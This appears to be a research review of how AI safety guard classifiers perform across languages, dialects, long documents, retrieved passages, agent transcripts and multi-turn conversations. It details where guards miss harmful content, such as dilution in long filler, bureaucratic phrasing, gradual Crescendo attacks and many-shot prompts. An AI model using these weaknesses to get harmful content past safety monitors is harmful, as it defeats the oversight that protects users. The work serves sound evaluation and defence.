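Kavumba and colleagues attribute the weak results of Llama Guard and WildGuard to poor transfer from English. This only partly explains Llama Guard 3's results, because the model was already well behind the best guards in English. Its error rates in Liu and colleagues' study imply an F1 score of about 76 on the English prompts, compared with 67 on all the Japanese ones.

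The lower scores on adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, are also hard to interpret. They could mean that the translation preserved the disguises, as the researchers conclude, or that it garbled the prompts. The human labels are better evidence, but the published agreement figures don't separate adversarial prompts from plain ones.

Translation errors also affect MultiJail, which other multilingual benchmarks and guard developers reuse. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, 11% in total. One translation turned a prompt about drugging a drink into one about stealing a drink. Such errors can explain odd results on single prompts, but in this study translation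 quality accounted for only about 1% of the differences between languages on particular prompts.

### Training on 13 languages and testing on others

A guard doesn't necessarily need safety data in every language it covers. Bansal and Mishra built CREST, a pair of small classifiers, on XLM-R, a text encoder trained on 100 languages. They translated MultiJail into all 100, averaged the encoder's activations for each language, and grouped similar languages into eight clusters. They then chose 13 languages with plenty of text, one or two from each cluster, and trained the classifiers on translations of Aegis 2.0 into those languages.

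Over six translated benchmarks, the larger classifier has an average F1 score of 86.1 in French, 86.1 in Italian and 85.3 in Portuguese, none of which was among the 13. It scores 85.7 in German and 85.6 in Spanish, which were. Bansal and Mishra also tested eleven languages with less text, again all outside the training set. The table shows six of them, with English for comparison:

| Language | Average F1, six benchmarks | F1 on Aegis 2.0 |
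|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 |

The averages overstate performance because some of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard scores higher on them by flagging more. On Aegis 2.0, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, the larger classifier loses five to seven points in Thai, Hausa and Icelandic. The smaller classifier's F1 scores on HarmBench imply that it caught 68% of the prompts in English, 55% in Thai and 84% in Javanese. It never trained on Javanese, so it is unlikely to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts better in Javanese than in English. It may instead flag Javanese text more readily, but checking this would require its false positive rate in each language.

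Bansal and Mishra suggest that performance is poor in Icelandic because its complex word forms break into many tokens, but they didn't test this. In their tests of transfer between languages, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi (85.6), and 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. So a lack of labelled safety data in a language matters little if the encoder covers that language and labelled data exists in a related one. Transfer between language clusters was weaker. Training on Chinese gave an average of 82.7 on Indic languages, compared with 86.3 for training on Hindi.

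Transfer fails more clearly when safety norms differ by region. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset with region-specific safety labels, the larger CREST classifier scores 56.8, while WalledGuard, an English-only guard of similar size, scores 67.4. CREST's wider language coverage gave it no advantage there.

### African languages and local policies

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that changes the language and the policy together. First, 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules that a chatbot should follow in the expert's country. Two other language models then wrote one short conversation that obeys the rules and one that breaks them.

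In one example, a young Nigerian asks whether to become a pastor because pastors seem rich. The chatbot replies that starting a ministry can be lucrative, which breaks a rule against presenting the job as a quick way to wealth. Most guards' general policies have no such rule.

The researchers translated the policies and conversations into African languages with Google Translate and scored the translations with an automatic metric. Native speakers of four of the languages checked 20 examples each to find the lowest acceptable score, and the researchers discarded any pair whose policy or conversation scored below it. This reduced Igbo from 388 test items to 98 and removed Tumbuka entirely. The final test set has 2,307 items in ten languages.

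Each guard faced three conditions: everything in English, an African-language conversation with an English policy, and both in the African language. The table gives F1 scores:

| Guard | Policy | All English | Only conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | fixed, English-centred | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | fixed | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | fixed, multilingual | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
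| PolyGuard 7B | fixed, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | fixed, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | supplied with each item | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | supplied with each item | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | supplied with each item | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

If half the conversations break the rules, as the design suggests, a classifier that flagged everything would again score 67. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard score below that even in English, probably because their policies don't cover the local rules. Their scores in African languages are therefore weak evidence of how language affects performance. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard provide better evidence, because they apply the rules almost perfectly in English and lose 12 to 14 points when only the language of the conversation changes.

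Translating the policy as well lowered the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard's score by another 30 points, although DynaGuard improved. Policies were harder to translate than conversations. Before filtering, the Igbo translations had an average quality score of 92 for conversations and 43 for policies. On this evidence, an operator using gpt-oss-safeguard would do better to leave the policy in English.

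Abdullahi and colleagues chart the false negative rates without giving numbers, but the F1 scores can be used to work out some limits. With equal numbers of good and bad conversations, NeMoGuard's score of 1.4 means that it missed at least 98% of violations. CultureGuard's 20-point fall in F1 must come from false alarms, because the chart shows that it misses more violations in English than in African languages. Its false positive rate can be at most 31% in English and must be at least 52% when both texts are in an African language. The researchers interpret its higher miss rate in English as a weakness in that language, but a guard that flags unfamiliar languages more readily would produce the same pattern.

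Error rates also differ among the ten languages. When both texts were translated, the models selected for this analysis misclassified 24% of Swahili items and 44% of Nyanja items, though the Nyanja figure is based on only 39 items.

### Rules written in the local language

*BabelSafe* avoids translation altogether. Zhao and colleagues took rules from 17 AI laws and guidelines in their original languages and had language models write test items directly in each language, for 13 settings from Arabic to Turkish. The simplest items are pairs of a request that breaks a rule and a slightly altered one that doesn't. Harder versions put the request into official-sounding prose with local references. Each cell gives recall, then FPR:

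| Guard | Simple requests | Official-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These misses more likely come from rules outside the guards' policies and, in the second column, from the bureaucratic style. Language can't be the main reason, because the results include English and Qwen3Guard did well on translated prompts in 17 languages. Of the guards in the table, only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each item, which probably explains much of its lead.

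### Mixed languages, romanised text and dialect

Many people switch languages within a sentence or write their language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. *PolyGuard* reports that Llama Guard 2 dropped from 77.5 on English prompts to 65.9 on CSRT, a set of harmful prompts that mix languages, while Llama Guard 3 did not drop (79.7 and 79.8). On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 scored 67.4 in English, 66.9 on mixed text and 62.2 on fully translated text. The English words left in a mixed sentence may help the guard.

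Newer guards aren't necessarily better at this. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 score of 56 on CSRT, which implies that it caught about 39% of the prompts, compared with 63% on MultiJail. Llama Guard 3 scored 61 on CSRT in the same tests but 80 in *PolyGuard*, so the two teams probably used different set-ups or labels.

For romanised text, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give both error rates by language. They used a collection of short test sentences about hate speech, which native speakers wrote or checked in eleven languages. The harmful sentences are hateful but contain no slurs or insults. The harmless ones look similar to hate speech, for example because they quote it in order to object to it. Each cell gives FPR, then FNR:

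| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% / 9.3% | 63.5% / 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% / 24.3% | 61.2% / 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

Both guards can hardly tell harmful Hindi sentences from harmless ones, even though their false positive rate (FPR) is lowest in Hindi. Their AUROC is 0.54, close to chance, while individual native speakers reach a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and 1 minus the FPR) of 92%. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average AUROC in nine other languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but left romanised Hindi at 0.54 and Arabic below 0.6. PolyGuard did no better on either, although its training data included both Hindi and Arabic.

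The false positive rates would be lower on ordinary messages, because the harmless sentences are deliberately difficult. The guards' developers also built them to judge requests to a chatbot, not hateful statements. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online safety company. The Hindi sentences are only in Latin letters, so the test can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language. That would take the same sentences in both scripts. *BanglaShield* (2026) introduces a benchmark for Bangla with native-script, romanised and mixed prompts.

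Sabadin and colleagues also warn that rankings of languages can reflect chance. If a guard had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 items per language would still show, on average, a gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages. The differences for Arabic and romanised Hindi are far too large to be noise of this kind, but many smaller differences in multilingual tables could be.

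Dialect can cause errors even within English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than harmless prompts in standard American English. Another filter missed toxic prompts slightly more often when they were in dialect. Adding a comparable amount of typing errors didn't reproduce the pattern, which suggests that dialect itself matters, not just unusual spelling. The gaps for Indian English were close to zero. These figures may not apply to chatbot guards, since the filters tested read descriptions of images.

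### Separating the language from the difficulty of the prompt

Language models themselves don't always become less safe outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages, and 22 configurations answered unsafely most often in English. These include all 16 configurations of Grok, which answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Some configurations are the same model at different sampling settings, so the 22 represent fewer than 22 models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a separate multi-language exercise, found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though the difference varied by type of harm.

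These studies measure what models answer, not what guards flag, and a guard can do worse in a language where the model does better. Suppose a guard in front of Grok misses 30% of harmful prompts in English and 50% in Bengali. If the guard's errors and Grok's are independent, about 6.6% of harmful prompts would get past both in English and 6.2% in Bengali. An end-to-end test would make the system look equally safe in both languages and hide the guard's weakness in Bengali.

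The method that Zhang, Patel and colleagues used could still be valuable for guards. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. For model $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, let $p$ be the probability of a safe response. Then:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_i\,(\theta_j - \beta_i - \gamma_L + \delta_{jL} - \tau_{iL})$$

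The left side is the log-odds of a safe response, which is 0 when safe and unsafe responses are equally likely and rises as a safe one becomes more likely. On the right, $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for the language. The term $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty the language adds for every model and prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones.

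For a guard, flagging a harmful prompt would count as a safe response. If $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 1$ and the other terms are zero, the guard flags an English prompt with probability 73%. A language term $\gamma$ of 0.5 lowers this to 62% for every prompt of the same difficulty. If one prompt also has a $\tau$ of 1.5, the probability falls to 27%, and a reviewer should check that prompt for a bad translation or a local difference in meaning. In MultiJail, six of the 50 most extreme $\tau$ values belonged to severe mistranslations.

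The method would also make comparisons between languages fairer when their test items differ, as they do in UbuntuGuard after filtering. It would also show whether a drop in performance on Yoruba is common to all guards ($\gamma$) or specific to one ($\delta$), which matters to a company choosing between them.

To study guards this way, an evaluator would have to fit the statistical model to benign prompts as well as harmful ones. A language model counts as safer in Javanese if it refuses more harmful prompts there, but by that measure a guard that flags all Javanese text would look equally good. If the chance of a flag rises on both kinds of prompt, the guard has become stricter in that language. If it falls on harmful prompts and rises on benign ones, the guard has become worse at telling them apart. The estimates would also need many guards. BabelSafe compares eleven existing ones, far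 fewer than the 61 configurations in the refusal study, and repeated runs add no information when a guard always returns the same verdict for the same prompt.

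## What happens when the text is long or carries other material?

Most safety benchmarks consist of short messages. But users also paste in whole reports, chat for hours, and use chatbots that add search results to each question, so a harmful request may be a tiny part of the guard model's input. Guard models miss far more harmful content in long texts, even when the surrounding text is harmless.

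### A harmful passage in neutral text

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, collected labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one inside text from English Wikipedia. The combined texts had between 256 and 32,768 words, with the labelled item at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The researchers tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two versions of Qwen3Guard ran in both strict and loose mode. Mean recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words. The table shows seven of the configurations:

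| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | FPR, 256 words | FPR, 32,768 words | No readable verdict, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 19% | 20% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 14% | 46% | 36.0% |
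| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7% | 1% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% | 39.7% |

WildGuard has slightly higher recall than gpt-oss-safeguard on texts of 256 words. At 32,768 words, WildGuard's recall is almost zero, while gpt-oss-safeguard's is still above two thirds. A benchmark of short texts would not show this difference. Llama Guard 4's recall has already fallen to 25% at 1,024 words, about two pages of text.

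The last column needs separate treatment because Chen and colleagues count every unreadable verdict as an error, either a miss if the inserted item is harmful or a false positive if it is safe. If WildGuard produced unreadable verdicts equally often on harmful and safe items, it called about 60% of the harmful items safe, gave no readable verdict on the other 40%, and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the safe items. A system that blocks text without a readable verdict would then stop about 40% of harmful items and 43% of safe ones, so the guard would be useless. A system that lets such text through would stop almost nothing.

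Unreadable verdicts also obscure a change in the FPR. Averaged over all 15 configurations, recall on safe items changed by only 1.3 points (a fall according to the paper's text, but a rise according to its figures). Safe recall fell in the four configurations with many unreadable verdicts. In the other eleven, the guards flagged both safe and unsafe items less often as the text grew, with the average FPR dropping from 13% to 5% and unsafe recall from 71% to 21%.

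Part of the loss therefore comes from a general shift of scores towards "safe", which a lower threshold could offset. Suppose Qwen3Guard's scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example of a shifted threshold. Lowering the threshold until its FPR at 32,768 words returned to 15% would then raise recall from 33% to about 59%. That is still well below the 88% it reached on short text, so the guard is also worse at telling harmful from safe when the text is long.

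The false positive rates may be higher on ordinary documents than in this test, because the researchers first ran a group of guard models on the Wikipedia passages and removed any passage that one of them flagged.

### Dilution or length?

Adding filler makes the text longer and reduces its harmful share. A 75-word harmful prompt makes up 29% of a 256-word text but only 0.2% of a 32,768-word one. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of 8,800 texts of the same lengths, filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage.

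| Text around the harmful passage | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Copies of the same passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

The first set lost 33 points more than the second. Length alone should cause about the same loss in both, so the difference suggests that dilution, the shrinking share of harmful text, also caused misses. The 18 points lost in the second set can come from other effects of length, such as a limit on how much text a model can process. ShieldGemma flagged no inputs of 16,384 words or more, harmful or safe, which could happen if the model never received the relevant part of the text.

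The control isn't perfect, because repeating the passage also puts copies at the beginning and end, where guards detect harmful passages more often than in the middle. For prompts, the difference in recall was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. Some of the 33 points may therefore be due to the passage's position.

The kind of filler matters less than its amount. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with six of the guards on a smaller set, replacing the English Wikipedia text with real chats, code or Chinese Wikipedia articles. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell by 41 points with chats, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese articles.

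Dilution is easiest to see in a probe that averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose that each of 50 harmful tokens scores 3, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with an average above 0. With 50 harmless tokens, the average is 1 and the probe flags the text. With 950, the average is −0.8 and the text passes, even though the harmful tokens are the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, so they designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. A design that gave each token a learned weight made the opposite error and flagged too many long inputs.

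### From attention to the verdict

A guard model can do something similar to averaging token scores, though it doesn't average them directly. At each layer, a language model combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights, which add up to 1, so each extra token can take weight away from the others.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of attention that six guard models placed on a harmful passage at the last input token, where the model computes its verdict. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that share fell to between a third and a fifth of its initial value. The text had become 128 times longer, so the models still concentrated far more on the passage than on the filler.

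The experiment also measured the margin, which is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the text when the margin is above 0. If filler lowered the margin from 2 to −0.5, for example, the probability of "unsafe" would fall from 88% to 38% and the guard would pass the text. Filler shrank the average margin on harmful items in all six guards. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler, neither the attention nor the margin fell in this way.

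Across the 48 combinations of guard and length, a lower share of attention went with a lower margin, and a lower margin went with lower recall, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.83, respectively. Correlation alone can't show that one step causes the next, so the researchers also intervened in the models.

In the first intervention, hiding the filler from the guards raised recall on texts of 8,192 words or more from 47.8% to 70.2%. The same six guards had a recall of about 79% at 256 words. With the harmful passage hidden and an equal amount of filler left visible, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts. That rate is high for harmless text, so the method may not hide a passage completely.

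The second intervention increased the classifier's attention to the harmful passage. Attention is divided among hundreds of components called heads, and a few of them focus strongly on that passage. An eightfold increase in the attention that the most focused 5% of heads gave to the passage raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same increase in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The focused heads do affect the verdict, but increasing their attention recovers only a small part of the lost recall.

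### Documents added by a search system

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question. If the guard also receives this combined text, it has to judge a question surrounded by encyclopedia articles or company files. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes the guard's verdict.

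The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and added to each the five best-matching Wikipedia passages of at least 1,000 characters. The five guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two sizes of gpt-oss, a general OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard. For the output test, eight language models generated 54,179 responses, and each guard judged every response with and without the passages in its input.

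The researchers measured the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the documents are added. Measuring it requires no labels, but it doesn't distinguish new errors from corrected ones.

On average, 10.9% of input verdicts flipped, with rates from 3% to 24% across the guards. Every query was harmful, and 72% of the flips changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe". Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were new misses. After subtracting the flips that corrected earlier misses, its false negative rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

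The documents flipped output verdicts in 8.4% of cases. The responses had no labels, so the researchers judged 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% undid a correct verdict (95% interval 56% to 71%). For Llama Guard 4, 24 of the 30 flips they checked were new errors, but for Llama Guard 3 only 10 of 30 were, so the documents fixed more of its errors than they caused.

The first document causes most of the flips. As an output guard, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss had a flip rate of 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. Adding more documents can also change the direction of the flips. With one document, 50% of Llama Guard 3's input flips and 55% of Llama Guard 4's were new misses, so their corrections nearly balanced their new errors. With ten documents, the shares were 75% and 95%. For these two guards, the later documents reduced recall more than the first did.

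### How far does dilution explain the flips?

Dilution should push verdicts towards "safe", and it mostly does so on inputs. She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries with alarming wording. Adding documents flipped about 14% of the verdicts, and two thirds of those flips corrected a false positive. Documents therefore reduced false positives but increased misses, as long filler did for most guards in the Wikipedia test. The growing share of new misses for Llama Guard 3 and 4 is also consistent with dilution.

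Other results fit the dilution explanation less well. Nearly half of the 200 output flips that She and colleagues checked by hand went from "safe" to "unsafe", which dilution alone would not produce. The 200 included 50 flips on responses to harmless queries. The flip rate also changed little after the first document, although each further document reduced the harmful share of the text.

The topic of the documents matters as well as the share of the text that is harmful. As input guards, Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models flipped their verdicts less often with random documents than with relevant ones, while Llama Guard 2 and 4 flipped more often. Chen and colleagues found that recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful passage.

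She and colleagues suggest another explanation. Guards may associate informative, encyclopedic prose with safe content, so the documents would count as evidence of safety instead of merely drawing attention away from the question. The test with repeated passages can't separate these explanations because it removes the encyclopedic text along with the dilution. Comparing filler of equal length but different tone would be a better test. For now, dilution is a convincing explanation for the large losses over thousands of words, but a weaker one for verdicts that flip after a single passage.

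Two simple remedies had little effect. More reasoning lowered the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but it raised the share of flips that were new errors for four of the five input guards.

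A developer can avoid much of the problem by sending the user's question to the input guard without the documents, since the software can separate the two. The documents still need their own check, because an attacker can hide instructions in them.

### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent adds even more material to its context, including plans, commands to other software and the results they return. The developers of *AprielGuard* built 4,326 simulated transcripts of such work, up to 32,000 tokens long, and tested guards on them. The table compares the results with those on their collection of ordinary safety benchmarks:

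| Guard | Ordinary benchmarks, recall / FPR | Agent transcripts, recall / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68% / 5% | 23% / 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 67% / 6% | 21% / 32% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94% / 18% | 25% / 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 90% / 15% | 28% / 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 86% / 13% | 86% / 83% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86% / 14% | 46% / 2% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 89% / 11% | 77% / 2% |

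Most guards flag much less on the transcripts, but the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian flags nearly everything. Its recall stays at 86%, so without the false positive rate it would look like the most reliable guard in the table.

Length is only one possible cause, because the transcripts also differ in format and subject. About 42% of the transcripts labelled safe contain an attack on the agent that doesn't break the content policy. Flagging such an attack counts as a false positive, which may explain part of Llama Guard 4's 32% false-positive rate. AprielGuard's lead needs independent confirmation, since its developers created the test.

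### Judging the last message or the whole conversation

In the Wikipedia test, the harmful passage was complete wherever it appeared, but in a conversation the harm may be spread over many messages. For example, a user might ask harmless-looking questions about a person, and the answers together might reveal where that person lives.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define such cases formally. The conversation as a whole must break the policy. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ (a user message and its response) on its own, and $G$ a score that also takes account of the earlier turns. With thresholds $\tau$ and $\theta$, the definition requires:

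$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \ge \theta$$

A conversation qualifies if the guard flags none of its turns when each is read alone, but flags at least one when it is read with the conversation so far. This depends on the guard and threshold, since a stricter guard might flag one of the turns on its own.

Llama Guard's usual prompt includes the conversation but instructs the model to classify only the last message. The multi-turn version in *TRACE* still has Llama Guard 3 classify the last message, but with instructions to consider how the requests are developing and to flag a harmless-looking message if the conversation is heading towards harm.

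Few published tests report a guard model's errors by number of turns. In one, *PsychoPass* (2026) removed the final turns from six-turn conversations to see how early a detector could recognise an adversarial one. With all six turns, Llama Guard 4's recall was 24% and its precision 43%. Without the last turn, recall fell to 16% and precision to 29%. A simple classifier based on how the wording changes over the conversation caught 72% of adversarial conversations with all six turns, but its precision was only 32%. The published scores seem to imply that it flagged over 40% of the benign conversations and that Llama Guard 4 flagged about 9%.

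*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) compares single messages with whole histories more directly. It uses 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations with a similar number of turns from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A second set of 149 attacks comes from Crescendo, an automated method that approaches a harmful topic gradually. The main detector, GradSafe, calculates how the protected model's parameters would have to change to make the model begin its reply with "Sure", and compares that change with the typical change for unsafe prompts.

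The detectors scored each user message alone, groups of three consecutive messages, or all user messages at once. In the first two cases, the highest score counted for the whole conversation. The table gives AUROC:

| Detector | Attacks | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe on Llama 3.1 8B | human-written | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GradSafe on Qwen2.5 7B | human-written | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
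| Llama Guard 3 | human-written | not reported | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GradSafe on Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Crescendo | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On Llama, GradSafe did worse with more context. In conversations with at least seven user messages, its AUROC was 0.86 on single messages and 0.74 on the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, but on Qwen GradSafe did better with more context, although no setting worked well. Dilution therefore isn't a general reason to ignore the history.

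Llama Guard's values below 0.5 mean that it usually gave attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations. Two features of the test help explain this. The detectors saw only the user's messages, while the harmful content in a successful Crescendo attack typically appears in the chatbot's replies. The WildChat conversations also include some jailbreak attempts and sensitive discussions, which the researchers kept as normal traffic. The result is strong evidence against relying on an input guard alone to catch gradual attacks, but the test didn't measure how well Llama Guard would judge the replies.

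Other guards seem to do much better with the full transcript. Mishra and colleagues tested two small guards on 750 gradually escalating conversations from CoSafe and 222 ordinary ones from ShareGPT. Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.997, and Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) had 0.695. Both had scored close to 1 on generated conversations.

The design of the test may have made it easier. The harmful and ordinary conversations come from different sources, so a guard could partly rely on their style. A guard could also score well by recognising a plainly harmful final message, without combining anything from earlier turns. The test does avoid a serious flaw in CoSafe itself by giving every conversation three user messages. In CoSafe, every gradual attack has three and every direct attack has one, so counting messages separates them perfectly.

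Adding a single chatbot reply to a request can change a classifier's verdict. *Poly-Guard* (2025), the first version of the GuardSet-X benchmark, tests classifiers on requests on legal subjects, both alone and followed by a chatbot's answer. On three of the test sets, adding the answer lowered LLM Guard's recall from 40–47% to 20–32%. WildGuard's recall changed by at most 2 points, and recall for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails rose by 2 to 8 points.

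These effects matter for research that uses a guard as a judge. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user pursue a harmful goal with three language models and used Llama Guard 4 to label every reply. The share of replies labelled safe fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% after 101 messages. The models may well have become less safe, but the guard's errors could also have changed as the history grew. Dilution would make the guard miss harmful replies and understate the decline. A history full of harmful requests could instead make it flag safe replies and overstate the decline, since Liu and colleagues found that an unsafe prompt makes Llama Guard 3 more likely to flag even a blank response. Salmani and Lewis left human labelling of the replies to future work.

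### Splitting the text into chunks

If a guard works well on short text, one remedy for long inputs is to split them. Chen and colleagues cut each input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on every chunk, and flagged the whole input if any chunk was flagged.

The cost is that every chunk is another opportunity for a false positive. If the guard's errors on $N$ chunks are independent, the FPR for the whole text is:

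$$\text{FPR}_{\text{text}} = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{chunk}})^N$$

If a classifier has a 1% false positive rate per chunk and its errors are independent, a harmless text split into 32 chunks has a $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 27.5%, chance of being flagged at least once. For a harmless conversation of 20 messages, checked one message at a time at the same rate, the chance is about 18%.

To keep the FPR across all 32 chunks at 1%, an operator would need an FPR of about 0.03% per chunk, which requires a much higher threshold. If benign and harmful scores follow bell curves whose averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example, raising the threshold this much would lower recall on a single harmful chunk from 57% to 18%.

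Real errors are rarely independent. Chunks from one document share a subject and style, so false positives tend to cluster in certain documents, and the FPR for the whole text is lower than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues measured it for six guards:

| Text length | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22% (4 chunks) | 14% (1 chunk) |
| 4,096 words | 44% (64 chunks) | 22% (8 chunks) |
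| 32,768 words | 75% (512 chunks) | 35% (64 chunks) |

Most of these chunks contain only Wikipedia text that the researchers had already screened. With 512-word chunks, the increase from 14% to 35% corresponds to an FPR of only about 0.4% per added chunk. An ordinary, unscreened company document could produce more false positives.

To limit the downside of splitting, the final version of the method first runs the guard on the whole text. If the guard flags the text, that result stands. Otherwise, the method chooses a chunk size, or no splitting at all, based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. On held-out Wikipedia texts, the six guards' average F1 score rose from 64.9 to 82.0. The published figures imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%, while the false positive rate rose from 17% to 29%.

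Even without splitting the text, lowering the threshold until the FPR reached 29% would have raised recall to about 69%, under the same bell-curve assumption. So splitting the text accounts for roughly half of the gain, although this estimate uses averages over six different guards.

The gain also depends on the guard. Llama Guard 3's F1 score rose from 50.0 to 77.4, Qwen3Guard's from 80.3 to 85.2 and PolyGuard's from 80.8 to 82.8. The method required 1.4 times as much processing as a single run on 256-word inputs and 2.9 times as much on 32,768-word inputs.

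Chen and colleagues also tested the method on two kinds of long attack. Average recall rose from 74% to 100% on prompts that put many harmful examples before the real request, and from 65% to 81% on harmful requests hidden in generated text. Neither set contains harmless prompts, so these results don't measure how often the method would block long ones.

The second remedy leaves the text whole and sharpens the attention of the heads that focus on harmful passages. It raised the average F1 score to 76.4, with a false positive rate of 22%, but required 1.5 to 1.8 times as much processing. Customers of a moderation API can split text into chunks themselves, but they can't use this method because it requires access to the guard's internal calculations.

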